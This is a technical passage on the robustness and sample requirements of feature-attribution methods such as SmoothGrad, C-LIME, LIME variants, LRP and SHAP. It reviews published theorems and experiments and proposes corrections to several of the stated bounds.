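| $\lvert x\rvert$ at the kink | 1 | 1.09 |
| Ramp of width 0.001, σ = 1 | 399 | 0.09 |

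C-LIME needs 2.5 times as many copies as SmoothGrad for $x^2$. For a quadratic model with $d$ features, the same formula gives a factor of $(d+4)/2$, or 9.5 for 15 features, because each copy gives SmoothGrad $d$ derivatives but gives C-LIME only one output. For the ramp, SmoothGrad needs more than 4,000 times as many copies as C-LIME, because nearly every SmoothGrad copy misses the slope, while every C-LIME output shows which side of the slope the copy fell on.

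### How many copies the theorems require

Agarwal and colleagues give a sample size for each method. Their Proposition 1 covers SmoothGrad. If the gradient is never longer than $\nabla f_{\max}$ and

$$n \ge C\,\Bigl(\frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{\epsilon}\Bigr)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

then the sampled explanation at a fixed input lies within $\epsilon$ of the expected one with probability at least $1-\delta$. The paper does not specify the constant $C$. For 15 features, a gradient bound of 1, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 570 times $C$.

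The printed proof does not quite establish this result, because the proposition omits a factor of $d$. The proof requires each feature's score to be accurate to $\epsilon/\sqrt d$ and then combines the features. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded numbers, this takes $2d\,(\nabla f_{\max}/\epsilon)^2\ln(2d/\delta)$ copies, about 19,200 in the example.

Treating the error as one vector repairs the proof and supplies the missing constant. Replacing a single copy moves the average gradient by at most $2\nabla f_{\max}/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that no single sample can change much, then gives

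$$\|\hat\phi_n(x)-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{\sqrt n}\Bigl(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Bigr)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example this takes 1,189 copies, however many features there are. As with the Lipschitz bound, the radius $R$ of the smallest ball that contains all the gradients can replace $\nabla f_{\max}$. For the loan model, an accuracy of 0.01 then takes about 300 copies instead of 7,100.

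Theorem 3 covers C-LIME for models with outputs between −1 and 1. It requires

$$n \ge C\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\bigl(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|_2,\ \|x\|_2,\ 1/\sigma^2\bigr)^2}.$$

An input with 15 features scaled to unit variance typically has length $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$. With $\sigma=1$ and the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the smallest term is $\epsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|_2 = 0.026$, and the formula gives about 128,000 times another unknown constant. At $\sigma=0.1$, it gives about 128 billion times that constant.

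The bounds for image LIME are even worse. *What does LIME really see in images?* proves that unpenalized LIME stabilizes once $n$ is of order $\epsilon^{-2} d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}\log(8d/\eta)$, where $d$ is the number of patches, $\nu$ the width of the weighting and $\eta$ the permitted failure probability. For 20 patches and a width of 0.25, $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$ alone is about $8\times10^{36}$. The paper describes this bound as "quite poor" for many patches or a small width.

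### The missing intercept in Theorem 3

In Theorem 3, the sample size depends on $\|x\|_2$, the distance of the input from zero. This cannot be right for C-LIME, because the slopes of a linear fit with an intercept don't change when a constant is added to every input and the model is adjusted to match. Under the theorem, though, if the monitoring system's temperatures are near 20 degrees Celsius, expressing them in kelvins multiplies the required number of copies by about 215. The explanation below is calculated from the printed proof and is not a published correction.

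The proof writes the expected explanation as

$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[a f(a)],$$

which is a least-squares fit without an intercept, although the paper says that its proofs include one. A model that always outputs 1 shows the difference. At $x=1$ with $\sigma=1$, $\mathbb{E}[a^2]=2$ and $\mathbb{E}[a]=1$, so the fit without an intercept gives the feature a weight of 0.5. The covariance formula of Theorem 1 gives 0, which is correct because the feature has no effect. Without an intercept, the line must pass through zero and can only reproduce the model's average output by tilting.

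Agarwal and colleagues remark that centring lets them ignore the intercept. Measuring every input relative to $x$ does make the two formulas agree, but it also sets the explained input to zero. The third term in the minimum is then zero, so the required number of copies is infinite.

That term comes from bounding the norm of $\mathbb{E}[a f(a)]$ by $\|x\|_2$. The bound does not hold for inputs near zero. If the model outputs the sign of its input, then at $x=0.1$ with $\sigma=1$ the norm is about 0.80, which exceeds $\|x\|_2 = 0.1$.

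Ordinary least squares with an intercept behaves much better. If the misfit has standard deviation $s$ and is no larger far from $x$ than near it, the error formula above becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w_n - w\|_2^2 \approx \frac{d\,s^2}{n\,\sigma^2}.$$

The location of the input no longer appears in the formula. For outputs between −1 and 1, $s$ is at most 1, so 1,500 copies give a typical error of at most 0.1 in the example with 15 features. A high-probability guarantee would require more copies. Halving $\sigma$ multiplies the required number of copies by at most 4, whereas it multiplies the number in Theorem 3 by 64 when the $\sigma^3$ term is the smallest.

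### The robustness experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested robustness on the same three datasets and small ELU networks as in their equivalence experiment. For each test example $x$ they drew 10 neighbours from $\mathcal{N}(x,\,0.01 I)$, which moves each feature by about 0.1. They computed explanations at all 11 points with $\sigma^2=1$ and recorded the largest L1 distance between the explanation of $x$ and that of a neighbour. They averaged this maximum over the test set and repeated the procedure for different numbers of noisy copies.

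The average maximum distance fell towards zero on all three datasets. SmoothGrad levelled off by about 200 copies. C-LIME took longer and stayed further from zero. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this to mean that SmoothGrad is more robust for a fixed number of copies.

The curves combine two effects. If the explanations at $x$ and $y$ use independent noise, then for SmoothGrad

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi_n(x)-\hat\phi_n(y)\|_2^2 = \|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2^2 + \frac{V(x)+V(y)}{n}.$$

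Only the first term measures how the expected explanation changes with the input. The second is sampling error, which would appear even if $y$ equaled $x$. The curves therefore slope downward because sampling error shrinks, and the level they approach reflects robustness. By Theorem 1, that level is the same for both methods on a continuous network. C-LIME's curve is higher because it has more sampling error left, as the quadratic example predicts.

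The experiment is a mild test of robustness, because ten random neighbours in a space of 11 or 15 features rarely include one in the worst direction.

As in the equivalence experiment, both methods converged faster with less noise on all three datasets. Theorem 3 predicts the opposite. When the term with $\sigma^3$ is the smallest, it predicts that convergence takes a million times as many copies at $\sigma^2=0.01$ as at $\sigma^2=1$. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the worst-case treatment of the inverse covariance matrix in their proof causes this discrepancy.

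The model class also matters. Theorem 3 allows any function with outputs between −1 and 1, including functions with jumps, for which the misfit stays large no matter how small the noise is. An ELU network has no jumps and bends gently, so the misfit of a linear fit shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sigma^2$. Substituting $s\propto\sigma^2$ into the least-squares rate gives a squared error proportional to $\sigma^2$, so the error falls as the noise decreases, as in the experiment. The Poincaré inequality gives the same result for SmoothGrad.

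Lowering $\sigma$ speeds up convergence and so saves computation, but it weakens the robustness guarantee for the expected explanation because the Lipschitz constant grows as $\sigma$ shrinks.

The network whose training stopped early converged more slowly here too. One possible reason is that a fully trained, more confident classifier has a flatter output around most inputs, so its gradients are smaller and vary less. The experiment did not measure gradient variance, so it cannot confirm this.

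### Fresh noise and shared noise

A sampled explanation is not Lipschitz if the program draws fresh noise for each query. Two runs at the same input usually give different explanations, so the explanation changes while the input has moved by zero. The expected explanation's Lipschitz constant $L$ still helps if the statement includes an allowance for sampling. If each explanation lies within $\epsilon$ of its expected value with probability $1-\delta$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

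$$\|\hat\phi_n(x)-\hat\phi_n(y)\|_2 \le L\,\|x-y\|_2 + 2\epsilon.$$

For nearby inputs, the allowance for sampling error can exceed the change in the expected explanation. Near the kink of $|x|$, with $\sigma=1$ and 100 noisy copies, two independently sampled explanations of the same input typically differ by 0.14, while moving the input by 0.01 changes the expected explanation by only 0.008. Reducing the typical sampling difference to 0.008 takes about 31,000 copies.

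A program can instead draw the noise once and add the same $n$ noise vectors to every input. Each input then always gets the same explanation, and the errors at nearby inputs largely cancel when we compare their explanations. In the example with 100 copies and a step of 0.01, the random part of the difference falls from 0.14 to about 0.013.

With shared noise, SmoothGrad explanations of a ReLU network still jump, because the average of finitely many piecewise constant gradients is also piecewise constant. For $|x|$, the explanation jumps by $2/n$ whenever a noisy copy crosses zero. Over the step of 0.01, no copy crosses zero in 67 per cent of cases, so the explanation stays the same. In the other cases, it jumps by 0.02 or more.

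C-LIME with shared noise does have a finite Lipschitz constant for ReLU networks. With fixed noise vectors, the fitted weights are a fixed linear function of the $n$ model outputs, and each output changes by at most $\nabla f_{\max}\|x-y\|_2$. Put the standardised noise vectors in the rows of a matrix and subtract the mean of each column. If $s_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which this matrix can lengthen a vector, the sampled explanation has a Lipschitz constant of at most

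$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\nabla f_{\max}}{\sigma\,s_{\min}} \approx \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/n}}.$$

For 15 features, this is about $1.63\,\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$ with 100 copies and $1.14\,\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$ with 1,000, compared with $0.80\,\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$ for the expected explanation. A user can compute $s_{\min}$ exactly for the noise in use. This is also a calculation, and it covers only stability, because an unlucky noise draw gives similar errors at all nearby inputs.

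Proposition 1 and Theorem 3 apply to a single input fixed before the noise is drawn. To cover 10,000 loan applicants at once, we can divide $\delta$ by 10,000, which raises the requirement in Proposition 1 only from 570 to about 1,490 times the constant.

If each query uses fresh noise, some explanations will eventually have a large error, no matter how many copies each query uses. Someone can exploit this by running the method repeatedly and presenting only an explanation with a large error. If 5 per cent of runs fall outside the permitted error, 14 runs give a better than even chance of getting at least one such explanation.

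With shared noise, a guarantee can cover all inputs in a bounded region if both the expected and the sampled explanation are Lipschitz, because it is then enough to control the error on a fine grid. With 15 features and 100 grid points along each, the grid has $10^{30}$ points. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of grid points, so it rises from 1,189 in the earlier example to about 16,900. For SmoothGrad, this argument needs a model with bounded curvature, which excludes ReLU networks.

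### LIME variants that aim for repeatable results

Standard LIME also selects features, so small sampling errors can change which features it lists. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times to explain a 500-tree random forest's prediction for one test point from a breast cancer dataset. Each run used 1,000 artificial inputs and selected five features with LASSO, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

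S-LIME chooses the number of artificial inputs to prevent this. LASSO adds features one at a time, and each time it takes the one most correlated with what the fit has not yet explained. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the sample averages that measure this correlation for the two leading candidates. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat v}{n}},$$

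where $\hat v$ estimates the variance of the difference for a single artificial input and $Z_\alpha$ is a normal quantile, 1.645 for $\alpha=0.05$. The factor of 2 is there because the test asks whether a second, independent run would choose the same feature. If the gap is too small, S-LIME computes how many artificial inputs would make it significant and starts again. A gap of 0.8 standard errors with 1,000 inputs, for example, leads to a new run with about 4,200.

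The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap, so no finite number can resolve a tie. Zhou and colleagues therefore set an upper limit, at which the algorithm selects a feature without a test. When both temperature readings in the monitoring system are equal, no stable answer exists for a method that may report only one of them. S-LIME also addresses only variation from the random seed, so two neighbouring inputs can still have different feature lists even if each list is repeatable.

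Tan and colleagues change the sampling instead. LIME turns each patch on or off with equal probability and then gives most samples a negligible weight. Their GLIME-Binomial builds the weights into the sampling by keeping each patch on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the weighting. It has the same expected explanation as LIME, and they prove that it converges to that explanation exponentially faster when the fit includes a penalty.

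Agreement between runs can be misleading. Their formula implies that at LIME's default width of 0.25, each patch is off with probability $1.1\times10^{-7}$. With 20 patches, only about one sample in 440,000 differs from the original image. Two runs of a few thousand samples will agree almost perfectly because neither includes a sample with a patch off. The fit, which has no intercept in their formulation, then gives every patch the same score. At a width of 0.5, about 30 per cent of samples have at least one patch off, so the fit has data on the effect of removing patches.

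### Averages of other attributions

Averaging over noisy copies also works for other attribution methods. The error again falls as $1/\sqrt n$, with a constant that depends on the method. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs. One version, LRP-β, handles positive and negative contributions separately, and $\beta\ge 0$ sets how much the negative ones count.

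For SmoothGrad, the worst-case range of a score depends on the product of the layers' weight norms. For LRP-β, Binder and colleagues prove a range that does not involve the weights at all. In a network with $k$ layers it is 1 for $\beta=0$ and

$$2^{k-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{k-1}$$

for $\beta>0$. With $\beta=1$ and 16 layers, this is about 3.2 billion, so independence from the weights does not by itself make the bound useful.

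For $\beta=0$, the bound is useful only if the explanation has few features. With 185 copies, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the error in a given feature's score is at most 0.1. But the scores are non-negative and sum to at most 1, so in a 224 by 224 colour image the average score is below 0.000007. An error of 0.1 would be more than 10,000 times that average.

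Binder and colleagues also measured convergence on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks by comparing two averages from separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies. With Gaussian noise, the median difference for averaged squared gradients was between 447 and 21,000 times that for LRP with $\beta=0$. Most of this gap comes from the methods' different numerical scales. After they scaled each averaged explanation to length 1, the ratio was between 2.2 and 5.0 for $\beta=0$ and between 1.0 and 2.1 for $\beta=1$.

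The gap widened with more copies. On ResNet-50, for example, the unscaled ratio for $\beta=0$ rose from 447 with 25 copies to 655 with 100, so the squared gradients converged more slowly than LRP. A few copies with very large gradients could cause this, as in the ramp example. The ratio for the gradient multiplied by the input stayed near 337.

Such extreme copies are one reason to replace the mean with a median. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, count how many noisy copies score a feature above some threshold. When the threshold is the true median, this count follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, which gives exact confidence intervals even for few copies. With six copies, the range from the lowest to the highest score contains the median with probability 96.9 per cent.

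The median, however, is a different explanation from SmoothGrad and does not have the Lipschitz guarantee. For $|x|$, the median derivative over the noisy copies is −1 at every negative input and 1 at every positive one. This equals the raw gradient, including its jump at zero.

### Whether gradient variance is noise

Averaging makes most sense if the gradient at each noisy copy is a single underlying explanation plus random error. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, find that this assumption fails for a neural weather model. Noise in the input moved the highlighted areas of the gradient map instead of making the values at each place fluctuate, so averaging the maps blurs them. In one example, the noise changed the prediction by only about 1 per cent but visibly shifted the map.

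In the monitoring system, for example, when both readings are equal, the explanation for each noisy copy assigns all the credit to one sensor or the other. The average explanation is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which no individual copy produces, and the gradient variance is 0.5. Using more copies reduces the error in estimating the average but does not change the gradient variance.

The average is a reasonable summary for two sensors, but on a weather map it can spread the credit over a region that is not highlighted for any single copy. Essafouri and colleagues therefore replace the average with a Wasserstein barycentre, which combines the attribution maps by moving their highlighted areas towards each other. The Lipschitz bound for SmoothGrad does not apply to the barycentre, because the proof relies on averaging the gradients directly.

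### Variation between SHAP runs

SHAP explanations also vary from run to run. The usual estimators remove a feature by replacing its value with values from a sample of background data, and they often try only some of the possible feature sets. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed each explanation five times with the model and input fixed, using a different random sample of 100 background rows each time. They used four tabular datasets, two of them on credit.

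The stability of the top-ranked feature depended strongly on the dataset. For one transformer model, the overall leading feature ranked first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs on the German Credit and Diabetes datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. A method that selects more representative background rows reduced this to 32.0 per cent. Explanations of high-confidence predictions were not reliably stable either.

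Euclidean distance did not reveal the problem. Hwang and colleagues compared each difference with a reference level from a random model. The share of comparisons above that level rounded to 0 per cent for Euclidean distance, but reached 49 per cent for the set of the top three features on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. They attribute the higher share to features with nearly equal scores, whose order a small error can reverse.

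Replacing the background data with 100 cluster centres made the runs agree much more closely, but it also changed what SHAP estimates. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 per cent of the top-three comparisons with an explanation from the full training data exceeded the reference level, against 6 per cent with random background rows.

Fixing the random seed is not a reliable solution. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting for sampling feature sets had no effect in the Kernel SHAP estimator they used. Even where a seed works, it shows the user only one of many possible explanations. They recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the rankings vary. This is slow, since a single run over the 9,000 test cases of the Give Me Some Credit dataset took about 24 hours on one GPU.

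## Stability measured against the model's own behaviour

A bound limits how much an explanation can change, but it does not show that the explanation should stay the same. The usual argument for stability is that the model treats similar inputs alike and a good explanation describes how the model treats an input, so similar inputs should get similar explanations.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio compares the change in the explanation only with the change in the input, an approach that assumes the model treats similar inputs alike. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample (Sushant Agarwal, first author of the SmoothGrad theorem, is a different person). They trained a two-layer network with 100 units on the circles dataset, a toy problem with two classes of points in the plane, and made slightly perturbed copies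 of test points. Every copy kept the label of its original, but in the network's internal representation some copies lay far from the original and close to points of the other class. They conclude that the explanations for two such points should differ, because the model behaves differently on them.

The example shows that a shared label is weak evidence that the model processes two inputs in the same way, though it does not show that arbitrarily small changes to an input can greatly alter the processing. Because the network is continuous, its representation of the input can change a lot only if a layer is steep or the perturbation is not very small.

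The argument has another gap, because attribution methods measure different aspects of the model. In the temperature monitoring system, the raw gradient can shift from one sensor to the other while the output barely changes, because the gradient measures the model's slope, which did change. The argument therefore works only if the aspect that the method measures is similar at both inputs.

### Three relative metrics

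Chirag Agarwal and colleagues propose to divide the change in the explanation by a change in the model's behaviour. Let $\phi(x)$ be the explanation, $r(x)$ the model's internal representation, such as the values in a hidden layer, and $h(x)$ its output before conversion to a probability or label. Relative input stability, relative representation stability and relative output stability are

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

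$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{r(x)-r(x')}{r(x)}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

The division inside the norms is entry by entry, so it gives the percentage change of each score, feature or hidden value. The maximum runs over sampled neighbours $x'$ with the same predicted label, and the small number $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite their names, all three metrics measure instability, so a lower value is better.

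The loan applicant with four years in the job has a SmoothGrad tenure score of 0.01587 at $\sigma=1$. A neighbour with 3.9 years has a score of 0.01841, which is 16 per cent higher, and the other two scores are the same for both. The numerator is therefore 0.16. We can write the loan model as a network whose first layer computes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3-x_3$ and applies a ReLU only to the last value. Before the ReLU, that value is −1 for the applicant and −0.9 for the neighbour.

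| Metric | What it divides by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| RIS | 0.1/4 = 0.025 | 6.4 |
| RRS | 0.1/1 = 0.1 | 1.6 |
| ROS | no change, so ε_min (here 0.0001) | 1,600 |

Both applicants have more than three years in the job, so the output does not change and the ROS value depends entirely on the choice of $\epsilon_{\min}$. In absolute terms, the explanation moved by only 0.0025 over a step of 0.1.

Scores near zero inflate all three metrics. The tenure score is about $1.3\times10^{-13}$ for an applicant with ten years in the job and $2.6\times10^{-13}$ for one with 9.9 years. Tenure is irrelevant for both applicants, but its score doubles, and the RIS for this pair is about 103, sixteen times as high as before. The raw gradient gives tenure a score of exactly zero. The printed formula then divides zero by zero, because $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero only in the outer fraction. An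 applicant with no debt causes the same problem in the denominator of RIS.

Chirag Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes to compare methods whose scores have different scales. Dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the whole explanation would also make the methods comparable. Doing this for both input and explanation gives a ratio of 0.82 for the applicant with four years and practically zero for the one with ten years.

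### The bounds that link the metrics

A layer with a small Lipschitz constant cannot turn a small change of the input into a large change of the representation. Chirag Agarwal and colleagues use this to relate the metrics. Let $L_1$ be the Lipschitz constant from the input to the representation and $L_2$ the constant from the representation to the output. They state that

$$\mathrm{RIS} < \lambda_1 L_1\,\mathrm{RRS}, \qquad \mathrm{RRS} < \lambda_2 L_2\,\mathrm{ROS},$$

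with $\lambda_1 = \|r(x)\|/\|x\|$ and $\lambda_2 = \|r(x)\|$.

The printed factor $\lambda_1$ is inverted. If $r(x)=x/2$, the representation and the input change by the same percentage, so RIS and RRS are equal. But $L_1$ and the printed $\lambda_1$ are both one half, so the bound would make RIS less than a quarter of RRS. The preceding line of the paper's proof leads to $\lambda_1 = \|x\|/\|r(x)\|$.

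Even the corrected factor requires a relative change to mean the length of the change divided by the length of the vector. With division entry by entry, as in the definitions, a valid factor is

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\max_i |x_i|}{\min_j |r_j(x)|}.$$

In the loan example, $L_1=1$ and RIS is four times RRS. The printed factor is 0.85 and its inverse is 1.18, so both bounds fail. Dividing entry by entry gives a factor of 6, which is large enough, but this factor is infinite if any hidden value is zero. The bound that links RRS to ROS holds under both readings as long as $\epsilon_{\min}$ does not take effect.

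In both inequalities, the change in the explanation appears on both sides and cancels, leaving only a statement about how fast the representation or the output changes. That statement holds just as well for an explanation made of random numbers, so neither inequality limits an explanation's instability in terms of the model's properties alone.

### The comparison of seven methods

Chirag Agarwal and colleagues applied the metrics to three datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 criminal defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, with income as the target). They trained a logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each dataset. They then drew 100 test points per dataset, made 50 perturbed copies of each point, and explained all of them with the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigns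 random scores.

No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on RRS and ROS, outperforming the other methods by 12.7 per cent on average. The paper plots the metrics on a logarithmic scale and does not state whether the 12.7 per cent refers to the metrics or their logarithms. The median RIS was lower than the median RRS and ROS for all methods, but the three metrics divide by quantities with different scales, so this comparison means little.

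The SmoothGrad theorem probably does not explain this lead. SmoothGrad's noise and the perturbations both had a scale of 0.05. If that scale is a standard deviation $\sigma$ in both cases, a typical perturbation of $d$ continuous features has length $\sigma\sqrt d$. With more than six features, that exceeds $2.5\sigma$, where even the corrected Lipschitz bound stops being informative.

The paper also reports that none of the bounds on RIS was violated and that they were on average 233 per cent above the measured values. The bounds held for the random control too, as they should if the explanation cancels. The inverted $\lambda_1$ would not necessarily have caused violations, because a layer of 100 units can easily produce a vector longer than the input, which makes the printed factor larger than the corrected one.

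Two details of the set-up weaken the results. First, the paper describes perturbing binary features by replacing each value with a random draw that equals 1 with probability 0.03. Read literally, this switches off 97 per cent of the features that were on, so the perturbation is not small. Second, the network's "representation" is the hidden values before the ReLU, which are a linear function of the input. RRS can still reflect a unit switching off, because a value that crosses zero changes by more than 100 per cent. But a hidden value that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 changes by 200 per cent without switching the unit on or off.

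OpenXAI, an open-source benchmark for attribution methods, later adopted the three metrics.

### What removal-based methods inherit from the model

Other results use the smoothness of the model to bound how much an explanation can change. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) study methods that remove features and measure how the output changes, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Let $f(x_S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. A method can fill in the missing features with fixed baseline values, with values drawn from the data regardless of the known features (marginal removal), or with values drawn from the data given the known features (conditional removal).

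The method then combines the outputs $f(x_S)$ into scores. Leave-one-out compares the output on all features with the output after removing one feature. The Banzhaf value resembles the Shapley value that SHAP uses, but averages a feature's contribution over all sets with equal weight. RISE scores a feature by the average output over the sets that include it.

Lin and colleagues assume that the model is $L$-Lipschitz everywhere. Their Theorem 1 then states, for baseline and marginal removal, that

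$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values, and the same without the factor 2 for RISE. The proof is short. Filling in missing features does not make the model steeper, so each $f(x_S)$ is also $L$-Lipschitz. Each score averages differences between two such outputs and can change by at most $2L\|x-x'\|_2$. Combining $d$ scores into one vector adds the factor $\sqrt d$.

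The theorem needs no bound on curvature, unlike a guarantee for the raw gradient. The loan model has $L=0.245$, so its SHAP values have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.85, including at the corner where the raw gradient jumps. The actual constant is 0.2, set by the debt term.

Leave-one-out can reach the factor $\sqrt d$. Suppose an alarm reads 100 sensors and outputs $\max(0,\ \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_i x_i - 9.95)$, which is 1-Lipschitz. If every sensor reads 1, the output is 0.05, and replacing any one reading with zero reduces it to 0. Raising all readings by 0.001 moves the input by 0.01 and raises the output to 0.06. Each of the 100 leave-one-out scores rises by 0.01, so the explanation moves by 0.1, which is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as far as the input. The factor for RISE also grows with $\sqrt d$, even for a linear model.

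For Shapley values, however, the dependence on $d$ comes from the proof. In the alarm, each sensor's Shapley value rises only from 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the explanation moves a tenth as far as the input. A better bound is

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le 2L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for any number of features. This is a calculation, not a published result. It groups the feature sets by their size $s$. A feature's Shapley value is $1/d$ times a sum over sizes, and the term for size $s$ is the average output of the sets that include the feature minus the average output of those that do not. These differences cannot all change greatly at once, because each set counts for some features and against the others. For each size $s$ from 1 to $d-1$, the vector of $d$ differences changes by at most

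$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d-1}}\;\frac{L\,\|x-x'\|_2}{\sqrt{1-s/d}}.$$

Averaging over the sizes gives at most about $2L\|x-x'\|_2$, since $\int_0^1 du/\sqrt{1-u}=2$. The exact sum, including the set of all features, stays below this value for every $d\ge2$. For 100 features, this bound is a tenth of the published one.

The bound for the Banzhaf value is slightly better. Lin and colleagues show that its matrix of weights has a spectral norm (the largest factor by which it lengthens a vector) of $2^{1-d/2}$. The vector of all $2^d$ outputs changes by at most $2^{d/2}L\|x-x'\|_2/\sqrt2$, because each feature appears in half of the sets. Multiplying this bound by the spectral norm gives a constant of $\sqrt2\,L$.

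Conditional removal also requires that the output never exceed some $B$ in absolute value and that the distribution of the missing features not change too quickly with the known ones. If that distribution changes by at most $M$ in total variation distance per unit of input, then $L+2BM$ replaces $L$. For independent features, $M=0$. For two standardised Gaussian features with correlation 0.9, the formula in the paper gives $M=1.54$. If the model outputs a probability with $L=0.2$ and $B=1$, the constant rises from 0.2 to 3.3. This makes the guarantee much weaker, and a smoother model would not reduce the $2BM$ term, which comes from the correlation in the data.

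Conditional removal has an advantage when the model changes and the input stays the same. For baseline and marginal removal, the explanations of two models $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest gap between $f$ and $g$ at any input; the factor is again $\sqrt d$ for RISE. If the bank retrains its three-feature model and no score changes by more than 0.01 at any input, the SHAP values change by at most 0.035. For conditional removal, the bound depends only on the largest gap at realistic inputs. This matters because someone can change a model only at unrealistic inputs, keeping every real prediction the same, so that SHAP or LIME explanations don't reveal its use of a sensitive feature.

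Lin and colleagues also trained networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so encourages a small Lipschitz constant $L$. On a wine-quality dataset and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Shapley explanations became more robust as the penalty grew. Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as overly conservative in many cases, because $L$ is set by the steepest part of the model. The theorem gives no constant for LIME, whose weighting, penalty and intercept differ between implementations.

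### SHAP values are stable only if the model is

Stable SHAP values also limit how much a model's predictions can vary. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit from the fact that SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the SHAP value of each feature $j$ changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ within some region, the prediction can change by at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d$ there, so a model that varies more than this cannot have SHAP values that stable.

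If the SHAP values have a global Lipschitz constant $K$, the same sum shows that the model's own constant $L$ is at most $\sqrt d\,K$. Together with the bound above, this gives, for baseline and marginal removal,

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt d} \le K \le 2L.$$

Requiring robust SHAP values amounts to requiring a smooth model, up to a factor that depends on the number of features. SmoothGrad, however, can give a stable explanation of a steep model because its scores need not add up to the model's output.

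Günther and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts heart disease. The SHAP values for age were positive for some of one patient's 50 nearest neighbours and negative for others, even among neighbours of almost the same age. The researchers recommend showing users the SHAP values of similar patients alongside the patient's own, since a single value does not represent the neighbourhood.

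SHAP values can be unstable even when the model is smooth near the explained input, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least half a year in the job or earns at least 60,000 dollars, and all its applicants have five years in the job. The model outputs 1 for every applicant. With a baseline of zeros, the SHAP values for income and tenure are 0 and 1 for an applicant who earns 59,900 dollars, but 0.5 each for one who earns 60,100. The values jump because income decides the outcome when tenure is set to zero, although nobody in the data has a tenure of zero.

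### Smoothness with high probability

A global Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, and many models have none. Khan and colleagues therefore ask only that the model be smooth for most pairs of nearby inputs from the data. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$, radius $r$ and failure rate $\alpha$ if

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|_p \ \big|\ \|x-x'\|_p\le r\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

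The astuteness of an explainer is likewise the probability that the explanations of two such inputs differ by at most $\lambda\|x-x'\|_p$. Sampling pairs from a dataset gives estimates of both probabilities.

For SHAP with removed features set to zero, their theorem gives $\lambda = 2d^{1/p}L$ and an astuteness of at least $1-\beta$, where $\beta\ge\alpha$. With Euclidean distance, $\lambda$ is $2\sqrt d\,L$, as in the theorem of Lin and colleagues. For RISE and for methods that remove one feature at a time, the bound also grows in proportion to $L$ and $\sqrt d$. In experiments on simulated and real data, smoother models had more astute explainers.

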